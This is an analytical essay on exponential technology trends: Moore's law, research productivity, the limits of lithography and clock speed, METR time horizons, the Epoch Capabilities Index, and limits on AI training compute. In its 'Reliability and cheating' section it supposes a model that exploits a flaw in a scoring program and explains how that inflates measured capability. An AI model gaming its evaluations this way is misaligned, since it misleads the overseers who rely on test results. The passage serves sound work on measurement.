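Because inventors in the model try to combine every idea in every step, the model assumes that the number of attempts grows as fast as the pool of ideas. Basnet and Magee acknowledge that growth would otherwise stall. They point out that patents, research spending and the number of graduate engineers have all grown roughly exponentially, which makes the assumption reasonable for the past. It is much less safe for the future, since the number of engineers can't outgrow the population indefinitely.

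### Rising effort behind a constant rate

Moore's law shows how much extra effort a steady trend can require. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat the growth rate of a technology as the product of two quantities:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

Bloom and his co-authors found that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers at the time of their study as in the early 1970s. If density grew at the same rate in both periods, each researcher contributed less than 6% as much to that growth as before. Research effort must have grown by 6% to 7% a year to compensate, doubling roughly every 11 years. They also found rising research effort and falling research productivity in other industries, products and firms.

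A graph of chip density doesn't show whether research has become harder, but the difference matters for forecasts. If research effort had to grow 18-fold to keep density growing at the same rate, a chip industry that held its research budget constant would fall behind the trend. If it cut the number of researchers back to the level of the early 1970s, a doubling that now takes two years would take 36, on the simple formula above. The growing difficulty may therefore appear in research inputs before it appears in performance.

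Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on the research objects that exponential growth is an odd baseline. After 25 doublings, chips were more than 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds more than 30 million times as much density as the first did. Measured by added density, each researcher has become over a million times more productive. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but it doesn't help forecasters extend an exponential trend. The trend consists of doublings, so they need to know how much research each one takes.

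A comparison between fields poses a more serious challenge to the idea that effort drives progress. If it does, one would expect fields with more inventive activity to improve faster, but Basnet and Magee cite earlier work on 28 fields that found no correlation between a field's rate of improvement and its number of patents. This result and the finding by Bloom and colleagues can both be true. The design of a product may determine how fast it improves for a given amount of effort, while any field still needs more and more effort to keep up its own pace. Patents are also a crude measure of effort. The finding by Bloom and colleagues is more relevant to extrapolation because they followed a single technology through time.

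### Chips, systems and adopters

For computing to improve exponentially over decades, growth had to occur in chips, in whole systems and in the community of users. A lag in any one of these would have held back the others. Faster chips, for example, are of little use unless the rest of the computer can keep up and somebody wants to buy it.

Chips were unusually suited to exponential improvement. They consist of huge numbers of nearly identical parts, and more parts allow more computing steps. To fit twice as many into the same area, engineers have to make each part about 30% shorter and narrower, and they can then try to do it again. Cars have no such repeatable step. A car that travelled 1,600 miles on a gallon of fuel would be about six doublings ahead of an efficient model today, and engineers couldn't get there by shrinking all its parts. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his team at IBM worked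 out how to shrink transistors without producing more heat per unit of area. This also allowed chips to run faster, until heat ended the growth in clock speed.

Manufacturers then put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Whether this makes a computer faster depends on the work. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, had analysed the problem in 1967. If a share p of a task has to run in sequence, n cores speed it up by a factor of

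1 / (p + (1 − p)/n)

If p, the share of a task that cannot run in parallel, is 10%, 16 cores make the task 6.4 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. This limit was less severe in practice because, as the computer scientist John Gustafson later pointed out, people with more cores often process more data instead of finishing the same task sooner. If the parallel part of the work grows with the number of cores, 16 cores do 14.5 times as much work as one core in the same time. So the trend continued for whole systems partly because people gave their computers larger problems. Jonathan Koomey's data show that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled about every 1.6 years from 1946 to 2009.

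Growth in the number of users paid for the rest, including chip factories that became more expensive with each generation. The number of users of any one product tends to follow a sigmoid, so the industry has had to find new groups of customers before the old markets filled up.

This argument explains well why computing could keep growing for so long and where it might stall. It explains exponential improvement in general less convincingly. Methanol does not consist of billions of identical parts, yet its cost also fell exponentially, though much more slowly. The argument also does not determine how long a doubling should take.

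### A target that people worked towards

Moore's law may have lasted partly because chipmakers believed the forecast and planned for it. A company that expected its rivals to double the density of their chips on schedule had to do the same or lose customers. Manufacturing equipment suppliers, who have to start work years in advance, knew roughly what chipmakers would need and when.

A shared target would help explain why the trend was so regular. Managers can assign more engineers to a project that falls behind schedule, or spend the money elsewhere if it is ahead, so the pace stays roughly constant while the effort varies. This fits the 18-fold rise in research effort. It also makes a steady past weaker evidence about the future than it looks, because the trend would stay regular until the companies could no longer afford to maintain it.

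But a target can't have been the whole cause. Moore revised his forecast in 1975, from a doubling every year to a doubling every two years, so the target had to change to match what engineers could achieve. A car industry that published a target of 1,600 miles per gallon would miss it. And most of the 62 technologies that Nagy and colleagues studied had no famous law that set a target.

### Which conditions each mechanism needs

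The three conditions play different parts in these mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Technically feasible | Worth paying for | Same basic approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Costs are still well above any floor | Sales keep growing | Needed if the gains come from practice with one design |
| Trial and error | Better components remain to be found | Somebody funds ever more attempts | Needed for a constant rate, since a redesign changes the links |
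| Combining ideas | Science keeps adding basic ideas | Inventive effort grows with the pool | Not needed |
| Rising research effort | A further doubling is possible at some price | Research budgets grow as doublings get harder | Not needed |
| Chips, systems and adopters | Parts can shrink and engineers can remove bottlenecks | The market keeps expanding | Not needed if the industry can switch in time |
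| Shared target | The target is within reach | Companies lose business if they miss it | Helpful, since suppliers can plan ahead |

Feasibility matters in every row, but it usually means a continuing supply of possible improvements, not just one more.

The condition of economic value needs the most revision. In nearly every row, it has to be worth paying more each year than the year before. A technology can therefore fall off its exponential trend even if it remains profitable and keeps its customers and a stable research budget. A trend can end this way much more easily than through a collapse in demand.

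Of the three conditions, an unchanged basic approach has the weakest support. It matters when improvement comes from practice with a single design or depends on the links between components, but combining ideas works better when inventors borrow from outside the current approach. The strongest argument for the condition is still that estimates of b or d from past data may not apply to a new design.

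## What the exponential trends in AI measure

Farmer and Lafond could track the price of solar modules for decades because a dollar per watt, adjusted for inflation, is the same unit in every year. AI has no such unit, so researchers have had to construct measures of what models can do. Over the same years, performance doubles every few months on one of the best-known measures and rises in roughly a straight line on another.

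### How METR obtains a time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or two, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, and the longest take about 30 hours.

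The researchers first timed skilled professionals on the tasks. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. They estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves because they had no suitable human times for them.

Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times, without human help. A program scored the attempts, and the researchers counted each one as a success or a failure. To these results they fitted a curve for each model:

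p = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The fitted parameters are h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.7, so each doubling of task length halves the odds of success:

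| Task length | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

In the last step, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. Its slope gave a doubling time of 212 days (95% confidence interval: 171 to 249 days). The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the earlier steps don't use release dates. The method could therefore have produced a curve of any shape, which makes the straight-line trend an empirical finding.

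A time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, rather than the time a model can work on its own. Models usually finish much faster than people do.

### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. Most of the new values lay within the old confidence intervals. The new estimates gave a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, with faster growth since 2024.

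| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from the January estimates. In March 2026 METR corrected its calculations, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or two months of progress on the long-run trend.

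Sampling error is much larger. Using the older tasks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January 2026, METR published a list of the measure's limitations in which one of the paper's main authors wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The slope of the trend is more reliable than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises the estimates for all models.

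The newest values are the least certain because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore a lower bound, and this series can't show whether the trend continued after spring 2026.

METR released an update with longer tasks on 20 November 2026. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks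 that require judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

### The same years on Epoch's index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the other measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

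score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and they chose the values of C, D and α that fitted them best. Since models overlap on some benchmarks, this puts two models on the same scale even if they never took the same test.

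The scale has no natural zero or unit. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, and fixed the unit by setting that benchmark's α to 1. On their scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models' scores rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. The published index uses the same kind of scale, stretched so that GPT-5 scores about 150.

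Epoch's equation has the same form as METR's. The logarithm of the horizon takes the place of capability, and the logarithm of task length takes the place of difficulty. One would therefore expect a straight line on the index to become an exponential in hours, and it does. Ho and colleagues found that

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

fits the models measured both ways fairly well, with an r² of 0.85. Equal steps in capability then become equal multiples of task length:

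| Capability, C | Implied 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.6 minutes |
| 2.0 | 16 minutes |
| 2.5 | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| 3.0 | 11 hours |

Each half-unit multiplies the horizon by 6.3. Two forecasters may therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AI progress is linear or exponential, only because one plots the logarithm of the horizon and the other plots the horizon itself. The choice matters less for solar modules, because buyers pay in dollars.

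Progress over much of the same period looks almost flat on another measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing models by log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI's graph puts GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 close together, although they are almost three years apart. This measure differs in more than its scale, because it leaves out everything developers do after the initial training. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years seems to have come from that later work. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement.

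### The argument that capability has no good scale

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that establishing whether AI is improving exponentially requires an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, on which a one-unit step always represents the same amount. Lewis thinks no measure of AI capability has this property, though the existing ones may put models in roughly the right order.

On the ECI, the spacing between models depends on the logistic curve that Epoch assumes. On this curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark is one unit and a rise from 27% to 88% is three, if α is 1. Other curves could fit the data about as well and would space the models differently. The benchmarks also change over time, because their designers choose tasks that current models can nearly do. If newer benchmarks separate models more sharply than older ones, the index may rise faster even if the pace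 of progress stays the same.

Lewis objects that the exponential trend in time horizons may come from how long the tasks take people. On METR's tasks, a model's horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6 percentage points in its overall score, so steady gains in score become exponential gains in hours. He suggests this is because the time people need rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A mathematics student might need weeks for a problem that a specialist solves in an afternoon, yet few would say the specialist is dozens of times more able.

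Lewis also considers what would follow if capability were proportional to the horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes after METR's correction, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. The 426-minute gain between these successive versions would then be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which Lewis finds absurd. He would rather rely on economic indicators, which are imperfect but measure something people care about directly.

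### What task length adds

Lewis argues convincingly against hours as a unit of intelligence, but METR uses them more narrowly. An hour of skilled work has a meaning outside the test, and employers pay for it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's post announcing the paper, adds a reason to measure length in particular, which is that AI agents seem to fail more often because they can't string many steps together than because they lack the skill for any one step. The time a task took humans also predicted success well, with its logarithm accounting for 83% of the variation in models' average success rate between tasks.

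A defender of the measure can accept Lewis's explanation. If a harder task consists of several easier ones, the time it takes will multiply with each level of difficulty. This multiplication comes from the work itself, so a model that moves up one level can still do tasks that involve several times as many hours of work.

A model with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as useful, as METR notes in its list of limitations. Such a model might need human help half as often on a long project, but its failures would probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

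Nguyen and Fithian tested whether multiplying a task's length by a given factor always adds the same difficulty for AI. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, and used the data to estimate how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, while elsewhere it rose steadily with the logarithm of time. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

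Their correction mostly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and they do not dispute the exponential growth. They also compared METR's graph with their estimates of each model's ability before converting those estimates into human time. After rescaling, the two were almost identical, so METR's straight line may describe the odds of success on its tasks better than it describes hours of labour. They see no reason why difficulty should keep the same relation to time for tasks longer than the present ones. If difficulty rises faster, the horizon could level off while models improve as quickly as before.

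### Tasks outside the measure

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work. Horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. If these shorter horizons grew at the same rate as the original series, they would be three to four years behind it. METR's list also mentions a set of paid software jobs. A job's price should reflect the hours involved, but price did not correlate with whether a model succeeded, and the list's author still doesn't know why.

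Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues rated them on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear criteria for success or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each additional point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Success rates rose about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half, so messiness seems to affect how often AI models succeed more than how fast they improve, at least over the range METR could test.

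The measured length of a task also depends on who does it. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix problems in METR's code. Using experts' times instead would shorten the horizons, but the doubling time would stay the same if every task became shorter by the same factor. Errors that vary with task length, however, can change the doubling time. On SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspect that the people who estimated the human times underestimated how long the easiest problems take, which would have lowered the weaker models' horizons and made the trend steeper.

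Some tasks have no trend to extend because no model can do them yet. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does with some competence, but a poor guide to other tasks. He reprints a 2016 table of what AI could do, which lists neither programming nor mathematics.

### Reliability and cheating

A 50% success rate is rarely good enough at work. According to METR's list, some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon. The fitted curve would put its 98% horizon at little more than a minute, but the data can't support that estimate. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no scoring errors, according to the same list.

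In the original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would give, because each model's 50% and 80% horizons come from the same fitted curve, which has only two parameters.

The horizon also depends on how evaluators score cheating. Suppose a model solves 40% of eight-hour tasks properly, exploits a flaw in the scoring program on 20% and fails the rest. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40%, and with a β of 0.7 the horizon is 5.4 hours. If it counts as success, the rate is 60% and the horizon is 12 hours. On the long-run trend, an increase of that size takes seven or eight months. A consistent rule would still give a usable slope if models cheated equally often, but if newer models cheat more, the choice of rule also changes the doubling time.

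Data from real work suggest that both the task type and the level of reliability matter a great deal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents completed actual research tasks within the company:

| Human time required | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, months after Claude Mythos Preview had reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that METR's trend badly overstates what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. He points out that at 80% success, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's trend predicted.

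A rough calculation from OpenAI's four percentages partly supports him. A logistic curve through the two figures for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon barely grows, from 13 minutes to 16. Both results extrapolate well beyond the two data points for each month, and the mix of tasks may have changed between March and October. But they suggest that a trend can continue at one level of reliability while nearly stopping at another.

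### Claims that survive a change of scale

Replacing the horizon with its logarithm, the ECI or any other scale that keeps the models in the same order doesn't change the dates on which models first passed a given level. If no new model beats the old ones for five years, the graph is flat for those years on every such scale.

The measured size of a slowdown, by contrast, depends on whether the scale is logarithmic or linear. Suppose a trend predicts seven doublings, from a horizon of one hour to 128 hours, but only four occur, so the horizon reaches 16 hours. AI has then made 57% of the predicted progress on a logarithmic scale, but only 12% in hours. The base rate from other technologies, about a one-in-five chance of falling short by half or more over a decade, was calculated with logarithms. Anyone who applies it to AI should therefore use the ECI or the logarithm of the horizon, not raw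 hours.

Measured acceleration also depends on the choice of scale. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That ratio would be the same for the logarithm of the horizon if the two scales are linearly related. It would be smaller on a scale that gave less weight to the most recent points, and Lewis argues that nobody knows which weights are right.

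The choice of scale matters even more when a forecaster extends the line. A horizon that has just risen from 30 minutes to an hour in seven months will reach a working month, or 167 hours, in a little over four years if it keeps doubling at that pace. If it instead keeps adding 30 minutes every seven months, it will take 194 years. Both forecasts fit the two points perfectly. The doubling forecast is preferable because the earlier data form a straight line on a logarithmic scale, over a range from seconds to hours.

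The claim to test against the three conditions is therefore that the logarithm of the horizon, or the ECI, will keep rising in a straight line. Such a forecast is clearest when it gives a level and a date. Kwa and colleagues' extrapolation put a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031, and that prediction doesn't depend on how the graph is drawn. But its meaning does depend on the tasks used to measure the horizon. METR's original tasks are all self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. METR acknowledges in its list of limitations that a three-year horizon has no settled meaning, because it could describe a model that works for three years with regular feedback from a manager or one that needs no manager at all.

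## Technical feasibility and the limits of a method

Most explanations of exponential improvement assume a continuing supply of possible improvements. To estimate how much of that supply is left, one has to decide what kind of limit to look for. A law of physics, the maximum performance of one design, or a shortage of some input can stop progress, but these limits behave very differently.

A coal-fired power station faces limits of every kind. Because energy is conserved, it can't turn more than 100% of its fuel's heat into electricity, and neither can any other machine. A steam turbine has a lower ceiling, the Carnot efficiency, which depends on the temperatures of the steam and the cooling water in kelvin:

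maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

With steam at 600°C (873 kelvin) and cooling water at 27°C (300 kelvin), a steam turbine can convert at most 66% of the heat it receives into work. Engineers can raise this limit by finding metals that withstand hotter steam, or avoid it by building a different kind of machine. A drought may also force a power station to cut its output for lack of cooling water, but this restriction ends when the rain returns and doesn't affect how good a turbine could become.

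### Room left, in doublings

The distance to a limit is easiest to compare with a trend when it is expressed in doublings:

doublings left = log₂(limit / present level)

Suppose a power station turns 45% of its heat into electricity, and the limit for its turbine at the current steam temperature is 66%. The turbine then has log₂(66/45), or about 0.55, doublings left. Conservation of energy limits any machine to 100%, which is log₂(100/45), or about 1.15, doublings away. If efficiency had been doubling every 30 years, the turbine could keep up that pace for at most another 17 years. For a quantity that should fall, such as cost or transistor size, the number of halvings left is log₂ of the current value divided by the limit.

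Seventeen years is a maximum because growth usually slows well before it reaches a ceiling. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate has fallen to half its initial value when performance reaches half the ceiling, with one doubling still to go.

Counting in doublings also shows how accurately a forecaster needs to know the limit. If the estimate is off by a factor of two, the forecast end of the trend moves by one doubling, which is about seven years for the price of solar modules but only seven months for METR's time horizon. Even an error by a factor of 1,000 moves the end of a seven-month trend by less than six years. A very rough estimate of the limit is therefore still useful for fast trends.

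### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it completes per second. After decades of rapid growth, desktop chips reached almost 4 gigahertz (billion cycles per second) in 2004. The fastest now reach about 6 gigahertz, less than one doubling in more than 20 years. Customers still wanted faster processors. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) describes a market in which a top machine might be 10% faster than the next best and cost 30% more.

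The obstacle was heat. The power that a chip uses to switch its transistors follows the rule

P ∝ C · V² · f

where C is the capacitance (how much charge the circuits hold per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed. Under the scaling rules that Dennard's team at IBM had worked out, each generation of transistors was 30% shorter and narrower, ran at a 30% lower voltage and switched about 40% faster. The table compares this with what happens if the voltage stays the same. All values are relative to the previous generation, and the new chip has twice as many transistors in the same area.

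| | C per transistor | V | f | Power per transistor | Power per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage falls | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.43 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Voltage fixed | 0.7 | 1 | 1.43 | 1 | 2 |
| Voltage and clock speed fixed | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

As long as the voltage fell, a chip of a given size used the same power in every generation. If the voltage stayed fixed while clock speeds kept rising, a 100-watt chip's successor five generations later would use 3,200 watts. Even at a constant clock speed, power would rise by 40% a generation, so engineers had to find savings elsewhere and had little power to spare for a faster clock.

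Voltage stopped falling because transistors leak current. In the National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016), the physicist Bernard Meyerson dates the change to about 2003. By then the gate oxide, an insulating layer inside each transistor, had become so thin that electrons passed through it by quantum tunnelling. In 2007 Intel began replacing the oxide with a thicker layer of another material, which greatly reduced this leakage.

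The voltage still could not fall as it had before, because a transistor also leaks when it is switched off, and it leaks more if it is designed to switch on at a lower voltage. At room temperature, cutting this leakage tenfold takes at least 60 millivolts because of the electrons' thermal energy, however well the manufacturer makes the transistor.

This limit applies to one kind of switch, and it stopped only one of the trends in computing. Transistors continued to shrink, and manufacturers used the smaller transistors to add more cores. Meyerson predicted in 2016 that silicon itself would become unusable at 4 to 7 nanometres, where a deviation of one or two atoms would make circuits too variable. Chipmakers have since sold a "3-nanometre" generation, but such names no longer match any dimension on the chip, so the name isn't evidence against his prediction.

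### How optical lithography outlived its limits

Chipmakers print circuit patterns by shining light through a template onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating, called a resist. Experts began confidently predicting the end of this method, optical lithography, in 1977. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, drew on interviews with more than a hundred people in the industry to explain why the predictions kept failing. They all started from a formula in optics:

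smallest feature = k × wavelength / NA

Here NA, the numerical aperture, is a measure of lens size, and k depends on the resist and other details of the process. In the late 1970s experts took k to be 1 and NA to be at most 0.167, and they did not expect to use light with a wavelength much below 240 nanometres. These assumptions put the limit at about 1.44 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). X-rays and electron beams have far shorter wavelengths, so experts expected one of them to replace light before the end of the 1980s.

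They had a reason for the figure of 0.167. A larger lens gives a finer image but a shallower depth of focus, which is the distance the wafer can be out of position before the image blurs. The depth of focus is 0.5 × wavelength / NA², and chipmakers wanted it to be at least three times the smallest feature. With k equal to 1, the largest acceptable lens is the one for which

0.5 × wavelength / NA² = 3 × wavelength / NA

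The wavelength cancels, which leaves NA = 0.5/3, or 0.167. The 3 came from the margin of error that chipmakers needed at the time, so this value does not follow from optics alone.

They later learned to manage with a ratio of 1, which allows an NA of 0.5. New machines used glass lenses instead of mirrors, and Nikon and Canon found ways to make these lenses much larger than anyone had thought practical. Better resists and tighter process control lowered k to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in research.

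| Assumptions | Wavelength | NA | k | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light sources of the late 1970s | 436 nm | 0.167 | 1 | 2.6 microns |
| Limit predicted around 1978 | 240 nm | 0.167 | 1 | 1.44 microns |
| Larger lenses | 240 nm | 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 microns |
| Larger lenses and better resists | 240 nm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 microns |

The formula was correct throughout. Experts nevertheless underestimated the remaining room by log₂(1.44/0.24), or about 2.6 halvings of feature size.

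By 1994 they had moved the limit to about 0.2 microns and expected optical lithography to be replaced within three or four years, which was also wrong. Griff Resor says a later roadmap, which had optical lithography ending after the 0.13-micron generation, "didn't last long". According to the industry website SemiWiki, chipmakers eventually used optical lithography down to about the 14-nanometre generation. They adopted extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, for their most advanced chips around 2019, about four decades after the first predictions.

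The mistake was expensive, with IBM alone investing over a billion dollars in X-ray lithography. The engineer Fabian Pease notes that X-rays and electron beams failed to displace light even though they could print finer features, and concludes that a new technology has to be ten times better than an established one to replace it. The features that X-ray machines had to print also kept getting smaller. Henderson reports that the first machines were aimed at features of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 they needed to reach about 0.1 microns to be worth buying.

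Clayton Christensen came to a similar conclusion about disk drives in 1992. As Henderson summarises his work, individual components often improved far more than their makers expected, and the technology was too complex to forecast accurately. He also found that predicting a limit could bring it about, because managers who believed that a component had little room left to improve moved money to alternatives, and the component then stopped improving at that firm.

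### What told the real limit from the mistaken ones

Engineers had a correct formula for both clock speed and lithography, but the two trends were limited by different kinds of quantities. Clock speed was limited because the thermal energy of electrons, which no supplier can change, kept voltage from falling further. The limits in lithography came from lenses, resists and focusing margins that were only the best anyone had achieved so far. A forecaster can check whether the value of each term in a formula is fixed by a law of nature or merely reflects current practice.

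People inside an industry may be badly placed to judge the limits of its method. Henderson argues that years of small improvements to one design had turned assumptions about lenses and customers into tacit knowledge that experts rarely examined. Lens makers, resist suppliers and chipmakers all helped to move the limit, so many of the surprises came from outside the lithography machine itself.

Rising costs are a less reliable sign of a real limit. Lithography also became more expensive to improve as it approached each supposed limit, which at the time seemed to confirm that the limit was real.

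The term-by-term test can also fail. Quantum tunnelling through the gate oxide depends on the layer's thickness, and another insulator could do the same job with a thicker layer. But because tunnelling is a law of nature, an engineer in 2003 could reasonably have concluded that the oxide had reached a hard limit. For every term that seems fixed, it is therefore also necessary to check whether a different material or design would avoid it.

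The history of mistaken limits is also incomplete, because an industry can only discover that a limit was false if someone keeps working on the old method. If X-ray lithography had arrived on schedule, optical lithography would have stopped at about 1.4 microns, and historians would probably have blamed the limits of optics. Some limits that now look real may have ended a technology only because people believed in them.

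### Chips and electric power for AI

For AI, the trend that people most often test against limits is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It too is a product of several terms:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × duration

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval from fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run in its data, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

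In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade, given constraints from power, chip manufacturing, data and the unavoidable delays inside a training run. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible by 2030, and that power would likely be the first constraint, followed by chip manufacturing.

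A run of that size is 400 times as large as Grok 4's, or 8.6 doublings. At fivefold growth a year, or 2.3 doublings, the trend would reach that size 3.7 years after Grok 4's release in July 2025, in spring 2029. At fourfold growth, it would do so in late 2029.

The data centres for such a run don't exist yet. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision. If a run lasts 100 days and achieves 35% of that speed, each H100 contributes 6 × 10²¹ operations, so a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations needs 33 million H100s. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's summary, built by Amazon for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has the equivalent of about 700,000. On the same assumptions, it could train a model with about eight times Grok 4's compute.

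According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest single site has grown 3.3 times a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The estimate rests on only ten record-holders, and simulations of the measurement error gave rates from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 to take the record that summer with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and no site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. It then expected a return to the trend, with Meta's Hyperion reaching 3.7 million at the start of 2028. The fitted trend line would be at about 5.3 million by then, so the record would move back towards the line but remain below it.

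Growing from 3.7 million to 33 million takes 3.2 doublings, or 22 months at the recent pace, which again gives a date of late 2029. The 2024 estimate has held up well so far, although most of the construction it requires is still to come. A lab could also link several sites for one run, though Epoch AI describes this as uncommon and demonstrated only at smaller scales.

Power is a bigger problem. New Carlisle has a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, and at the same efficiency 33 million H100-equivalents would need more than 50 gigawatts. But chips are becoming more efficient. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* reports that OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. This implies that computation per watt rose by about a third each year. If that continued until the end of 2029, the run would need about 19 gigawatts,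 or half that if it lasted 200 days.

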